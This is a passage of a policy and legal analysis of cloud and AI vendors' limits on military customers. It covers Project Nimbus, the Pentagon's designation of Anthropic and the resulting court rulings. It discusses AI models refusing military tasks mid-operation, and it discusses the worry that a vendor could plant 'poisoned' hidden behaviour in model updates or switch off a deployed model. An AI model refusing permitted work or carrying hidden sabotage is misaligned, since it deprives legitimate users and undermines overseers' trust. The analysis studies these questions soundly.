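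These changes depend on salespeople asking the right questions before a deal and on employees speaking up later. None of them gives Microsoft a better view of what a customer stores. Relying on people is sensible, since they seem to have known more about the project than billing records showed, and an anonymous channel might have brought an engineer's suspicions to headquarters in 2022. But the channel won't help if the engineer's clearance forbids telling Microsoft anything about the project. For military customers, the work on clearances may therefore be the most important of the five changes, and Microsoft has said little about what it will involve.

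### The Nimbus contract

The Israeli government had tried to prevent its main cloud suppliers from cutting off service as Microsoft did. In 2021 it awarded Google and Amazon a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud and AI services to ministries, security services and the military for an initial seven years. In October 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a finalized version of the contract. The Wire, which republished the investigation, reports that the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. A company that cut off service would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

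According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These terms closely resemble the Pentagon's "all lawful uses", but they also bar the companies from suspending service. Officials worried that pressure from employees, shareholders or foreign courts might lead the companies to withdraw. The companies' willingness to accept such terms reportedly helped them win the contract over Microsoft.

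Earlier documents support this. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reports that a 63-page overview on the government's procurement website states that "Adjusted Terms of Service" are the only terms that apply. The Finance Ministry refused to release the adjusted terms, calling them confidential. In 2020, before the award, a Google lawyer warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable and that the government could change it on its own.

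Google also expected to have "very limited visibility" into what its customer did, according to a confidential report that its staff wrote in January 2021 and that The Intercept described in *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google had hired, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military, but Google did not follow that advice. It planned a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with Google, perhaps including signs of a breach.

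*Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, a New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald, conflicts with the leaked contract. It cites internal Google documents in which the government recognized Google's right to suspend customers who violated its terms of service or acceptable use policy. The final contract may have dropped this right. The right may also have survived but had little practical effect. Google's staff thought the policy was mainly about illegal content and computer viruses, saw a "relatively low risk" that Israel would violate it, and noted that the government's requirements would prevail over Google's terms in any conflict. The finalized contract is better evidence than a company's internal summary, but neither document is public in full.

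Google has maintained that Nimbus covers work on its commercial cloud by ministries that agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract is not aimed at sensitive military work on weapons or intelligence. It would not say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said that it respects customers' privacy and does not "have visibility into their workloads". The Finance Ministry declined to disclose the terms but said both companies had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", which sounds more like a confirmation than a denial. In 2021, one of the ministry's lawyers told reporters that the tender requirements did not allow the companies to end the service.

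The contract also reportedly makes outside investigation harder. If a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to disclose the order, they must alert Israel through a coded payment. The amount corresponds to the country's telephone code, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations, but neither said whether it had ever used the code.

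On the four questions that determine which limits a vendor can use, the two arrangements differ mainly in the last two:

| Question | Microsoft's contract with the ministry | Nimbus, according to the leaked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the hardware? | Microsoft, largely in Europe | Google and Amazon, in data centers they built in Israel |
| Who sees the data and prompts? | The customer; Microsoft sees its own business records | The customer; Google expected "very limited visibility" |
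| Who can change or stop the service? | Microsoft, one subscription at a time | The companies have the technical means, but the contract forbids it |
| Who decides that a breach has occurred? | Microsoft, after hearing from the ministry | In practice Israel, under Israeli law |

Microsoft's use of Dutch servers exposed it to European law, so it had a commercial reason to act as well as a principled one. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that European laws could lead courts to restrict services to Israel. The Nimbus companies built data centers in Israel partly to keep the country's data away from foreign regulators.

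### From a commercial cloud to a classified network

Microsoft could disable the unit's subscriptions because it ran the machines. On a US classified network, the host might be able to do the same, but a model developer such as Anthropic could not.

A host's contract terms on a classified network may also be closer to those of Nimbus than to Microsoft's standard terms. Microsoft and Amazon have both accepted "lawful operational use" there, and it isn't public whether their agreements restrict them from suspending service. If they do, a host that found a breach of its policy might be forbidden to stop the service even though it could, as the leaked documents describe for Google.

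Leaks to reporters could also expose a breach on a Pentagon AI project, since people talked to reporters about Unit 8200's work even though it was secret. But such leaks could be harder to get. Some of the strongest evidence against Unit 8200 came from Microsoft's internal documents about a commercial cloud, and the equivalent documents for a Pentagon project might be classified, which would deter most leakers. A model developer would also have fewer business records to check an allegation against. The cloud host would know how much computing the customer had used, while the developer might see little more than a payment.

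Vendors could copy Microsoft's method of asking the customer to justify a suspicious use. A contract for a classified network could let the vendor flag a pattern, such as a sudden rise in requests from one military command, and require the Pentagon to explain it to the vendor's cleared staff by a fixed date. If the Pentagon didn't, the host would suspend only that account. The vendor would need usage figures from the host but would not have to read every prompt. The Pentagon would have to agree in advance to let a private company demand such explanations.

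Microsoft has also ruled on individual military requests. In the weeks after October 7, 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help finding hostages, beyond its normal contract, approving some requests and denying others. The Pentagon later accused Anthropic of wanting a similar role. The Israeli government accepted Microsoft in that role briefly, when it urgently needed help, which is weak evidence that any military would accept such an arrangement permanently.

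## The Pentagon's response to Anthropic's refusal, and two court rulings

Anthropic refused to delete two bans from its terms, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare. Unlike Microsoft, it never cut off a customer, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Instead of accepting, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal court in California found the first designation unlawful in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the second in September.

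### The ultimatum

Dario Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 until March 4, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which had the emails, called the private talks consistently respectful, but the public argument was rougher. Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in a January essay, and news reports quoted Secretary of War Pete Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

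On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck's account, which nobody disputes, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to tampering. But he gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to fill orders for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

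The District Court saw the two threats as contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are a little easier to reconcile than that, since a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. But forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software makes little sense, so the second threat suggests that on February 24 Hegseth did not expect sabotage.

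Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### The orders of February 27 and the designations

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27 he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He wrote that the company would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic and that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

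Read literally, Hegseth's post meant that a firm selling boots to the Army could not buy Claude for its marketing staff. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this part of the order and asked the court to assume Hegseth had not meant it. He had not withdrawn it by late August.

Some agencies acted within hours. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for questions about nuclear weapons, sent the company stop-work orders.

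The Pentagon wrote its justification afterward. Michael's memorandum, which runs to four pages, is dated Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off all its systems within 180 days, which meant about September 1. (The appeals court's opinion dates this order March 6, according to Bot Mutiny.)

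Anthropic sued on March 9. It filed two cases because the Pentagon had invoked two laws, as Lawfare explained in its live coverage of the California case.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the District Court that full enforcement would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had written to ask what the orders meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The estimates come from Anthropic's executives, who had a reason to make the harm look large, but the government did not rebut them. It pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic was growing fast. Judge Rita Lin gave these reports little weight because they came after her preliminary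 injunction of March 26, which suspended the orders while the case went on.

So nobody knows how much harm the orders would have done if they had stayed in force. The injunction also left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. By September it had moved most of its classified work to other vendors, and Anthropic had lost most of its position on the classified networks. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, though in California the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place.

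Other officials were interested in Anthropic's new model, Mythos. On April 7 the company announced a project to use Mythos to defend software against attacks. It briefed several agencies, and on April 17 Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials. News reports in the court record describe the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, as one of the first agencies to deploy Mythos. The government's interest in the model brought Anthropic back into talks within weeks, but the designation remained in place, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider it.

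### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument starts from the premise that elected officials, not companies, should decide how a country fights. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces under laws that Congress makes, while a company's executives answer to its owners. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to one that becomes "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

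The word "embedded" is important in this argument because Claude was already in the Pentagon's classified systems and its contractors' products when the dispute began. For a time, no other model was available on the classified systems. A limit that would be a minor annoyance in a new product could therefore affect work that officers were already doing. By contrast, a supplier that declines to sell leaves the military where it was, and the military can plan around that.

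The most alarming case is a model that refuses a request or changes in the middle of an operation. Suppose an air defense unit under missile attack asks a model to rank the incoming threats, and the model declines because the request resembles an autonomous weapon choosing targets. The officers would have seconds to rank them another way. Even if this were very unlikely, a commander could reasonably want a supplier that had promised not to build such refusals into its product.

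Anthropic, by contrast, had said that separating Claude from the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A Secretary of War who took those words seriously might wonder whether the company would train Claude to observe limits that it could not get into a contract. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the courts that the company trains Claude to respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained this way might refuse some surveillance tasks even if no one had deliberately trained it to do so.

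Finally, the Pentagon argued that ending its own contracts would not solve the problem. Defense companies use Claude in products they sell to the military, so Anthropic could remain in the supply chain as a subcontractor. Michael's memorandum did not mention this concern, and the District Court pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors. Still, the concern is a real weakness in the argument that the Pentagon should simply have switched vendors.

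Together, these arguments are strong reasons not to buy Claude, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to stop buying it. They give less support to the claim that Anthropic endangered national security. That claim depends on whether the company could or would interfere with the military's systems.

### From live shut-off to "poisoned" updates

Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk from Anthropic had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into "an unacceptable national security threat". His main charge was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, so the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He repeated the charge in a March 17 court declaration, saying Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" Claude before or during an operation.

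A week later Michael signed another declaration, which dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. Between the two declarations, Anthropic had the chance to explain the deployment, in which it could neither access nor change a model it had delivered. By the summer the government's lawyers were warning of "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might train harmful behavior into a new version before handing it over. They wrote that live access "is not DoW's true concern".

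The revised argument is harder to refute because nobody can rule out hidden behavior in a large model, whereas an engineer can show that Anthropic has no connection to a classified network.

The District Court said the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests of each version would miss a planted flaw. It also said that concern about future versions was not an emergency, because the Pentagon decides when to install them. Finally, it noted the government's concession that any other company's model carried the same risk.

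That left trust as the only thing that set Anthropic apart. The government said it had lost trust because of the company's questions, its usage limits, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and its statements to the press. Distrust can be a good reason to change suppliers, but it is weak evidence of planned sabotage.

The government also conceded that the danger of a poisoned update existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have removed the danger by accepting "all lawful uses", the only thing Hegseth had asked of it.

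### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law behind the designation, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from a 2010 effort to keep counterfeit parts and malicious code out of military systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. In her reading, these words describe covert acts and do not cover a supplier that openly insists on a contract term, however firmly.

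Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. By law, the Secretary must determine that nothing less drastic would work and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth stated that no milder measures were available, but neither the record nor the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees discuss any. The Pentagon's rules also call for a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule.

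Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum said Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, and it listed hostile statements in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The usage limits had been in force for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic, and had done so without first giving the company a chance to respond.

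Michael's email of March 4 is hard for either side of this argument to explain. It is hard to believe that he feared sabotage from a company he was "very close" to a deal with. But the email also suggests that the contract really mattered to him, and that he was prepared to forgive the public criticism if Anthropic gave way. Lin's explanation was that one official was still negotiating while others prepared a public punishment. That fits the dates well, but it requires Michael to have taken part in both.

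Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she repeated that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. Her decision protects a vendor from punishment for refusing a contract term, but it doesn't help the vendor keep the Pentagon as a customer or keep its usage limits in place.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, mainly under section 4713 of Title 41. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls the act rarely used. Only the D.C. Circuit can review such a designation, and on April 8 it declined to suspend this one while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage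 the military's AI supply in wartime. This designation therefore stayed in force even though Judge Lin suspended the other one.

On September 25 the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law. That law covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" what it does.

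In the majority's view, Anthropic does this openly by encoding restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing things the company wants to prevent. Katsas cited the training that keeps Claude from helping with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the written "constitution" of values that Anthropic trains it to follow. He wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing tasks government users requested. He added that a recent dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

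Anthropic's good intentions did not matter to the majority. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority was also much less demanding than Lin about milder measures. It accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to the delay that would come from examining every contractor's every use of Claude.

The evidence for this reasoning is weaker than the summary suggests. In California, the government repeatedly cited refusals at the CDC, but those came from the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. The dispute over the operation was apparently the Anthropic executive's remark to a contractor about a use the company did not object to. The majority therefore inferred how Claude might behave in military use partly from a different version of the product and a conversation.

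The majority has a better argument on the law itself. "Any person" is plainly wider than "an adversary", and Anthropic does shape what Claude will do. The hard question is how broadly to read "otherwise manipulate" at the end of a list that begins with sabotage.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate," the last item in a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, should also involve deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, the 2018 law was not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She had hinted at this at the May hearing, where she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government.

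Her reading also avoids the odd result of applying the law to ordinary product design. Nearly every software company designs its product to block some commands. A database that won't delete records without a password, for example, deliberately denies the user a function. If that counts as manipulation, only the Secretary's judgment determines whether a security feature is treated as a threat. The majority might reply that the Secretary must still find an exclusion necessary to protect national security, but that requirement may not prevent many exclusions when a court defers as much as this one did.

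The rulings are easier to compare side by side:

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does openly restricting a product count? | No, the law concerns covert acts | Yes, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
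| Acting before hearing from Anthropic | A violation of due process | Permissible given the urgency, and any error was harmless |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The two courts applied different laws, so their rulings on the definitions don't conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, perhaps partly because Lin was also judging the February 27 posts, with their insults and boycott, while the appeals court reviewed only the formal exclusion. But both designations drew on the same Michael memorandum, which contains lengthy complaints about Anthropic's press statements. Lin's account of the Pentagon's motives seems closer to the documents.

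They also treated urgency differently. The 2018 law normally requires notice before an exclusion but allows a delay for an urgent security reason. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19, more than two weeks after the designation. The majority said the delay had done no harm because the company had a chance to respond after receiving them and failed to persuade anyone. Lin thought an earlier hearing could have mattered because the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology worked. The Pentagon quickly retreated from the claim about live shut-off, which supports her view, but Hegseth's refusal to reconsider in June suggests that better information would not have changed his mind.

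### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition, in which Anthropic warns that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth wrongly skipped the advance notice, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions and with Lin's ruling.

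Some outside lawyers find the petition persuasive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case.

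Full courts rarely grant such petitions, but this one has a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote.

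On April 2 the government filed its own appeal, asking the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, to overturn Lin's preliminary injunction. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final decision has since replaced the injunction, so the government now has to get that decision overturned. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED expects years of appeals over both rulings, and the designation under the 2018 law remains in force unless the D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court rules otherwise.

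Contractors can't wait that long. In October, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling doesn't require a company to stop if its use of Claude is unrelated to its Pentagon work. Some will probably stop anyway, because keeping two sets of AI tools separate is expensive and a mistake could lose them a contract. Part of the boycott that the government's lawyers would not defend in court could then happen without any order.

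Congress could resolve much of this by adding a sentence to the 2018 law to specify whether a restriction that a vendor has disclosed in advance can be a supply-chain risk. It could also ask more questions. The older law entitled the committees that received Hegseth's letters to an explanation of the alternatives he had considered. They did not receive one, and they did not ask for it.

### Whether the ruling reaches OpenAI

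The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having live control over a deployed model, but Anthropic had no such control. OpenAI says it does have some live control over its deployed models, because it runs the safety stack around them and updates the classifiers itself.

On the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of the 2018 law, OpenAI's control over its classifiers looks like a supply-chain risk. OpenAI is a "person" under the law, changing a classifier alters how the product operates, and blocking a request denies the user a function. OpenAI's good intentions would not change this, because motive is irrelevant on that reading.

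OpenAI's best defense would be that the Pentagon agreed to its safety stack. If the contract provides for one, a blocked request is arguably the product working as sold, not manipulation. OpenAI also accepted "all lawful uses", which Anthropic refused. These are good points, but Anthropic's two bans had also been part of agreed terms for more than a year, and that did not protect it once the Pentagon wanted them removed. The majority mentioned the refused contract term mainly to explain why the exclusion was not a punishment for speech. Its description of the security risk began with the restrictions inside Claude, and OpenAI's models have trained restrictions too.

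Suppose that in 2027 a military command wants to search purchased location data for Americans who attended certain protests, and OpenAI's classifier blocks the requests. The Pentagon says the search is lawful and tells OpenAI to lift the block. OpenAI refuses, citing the surveillance clause it added in March 2026. Hegseth could then threaten a designation, with stronger evidence than he had against Anthropic, because a safeguard would have stopped a real task on a military system and the company could add another at any time.

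According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company took Anthropic's place would have to give the Secretary what he wanted or risk a designation of its own. Employees of OpenAI and Google had filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the case.

Live control could help OpenAI in one respect, because the 2018 law requires the Secretary to find that milder measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic has to train a new model to change a refusal trained into Claude, but OpenAI or its cloud host can switch off a classifier in minutes. A court could say that Hegseth should have demanded this before excluding the whole company. OpenAI would then avoid the designation, but it would have to give up the limit.

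Lin's reasoning would protect OpenAI much better, because OpenAI announced its safety stack publicly and she held that open restrictions are not sabotage. But she was interpreting the older law, and a Secretary who wanted to punish OpenAI could rely on the newer one alone, under which any challenge goes to the D.C. Circuit.

The current ruling gives vendors a reason to let the Pentagon control their safeguards, as Google reportedly agreed to do with its filters. Giving up live access would not be enough to protect a vendor, because the majority also treated training as a form of manipulation. Only models with no trained refusals, or with weights the Pentagon can retrain itself, clearly fall outside that reasoning.

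The threat could work without anyone carrying it out. If an official mentioned section 4713 in a meeting about a troublesome classifier, OpenAI might raise the threshold without the public or most of its employees knowing. OpenAI has some bargaining power, since the Pentagon has just spent months replacing Claude, partly with ChatGPT, and would not want to start again. But the Pentagon now has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, so losing one would hurt less than losing Anthropic did in February.
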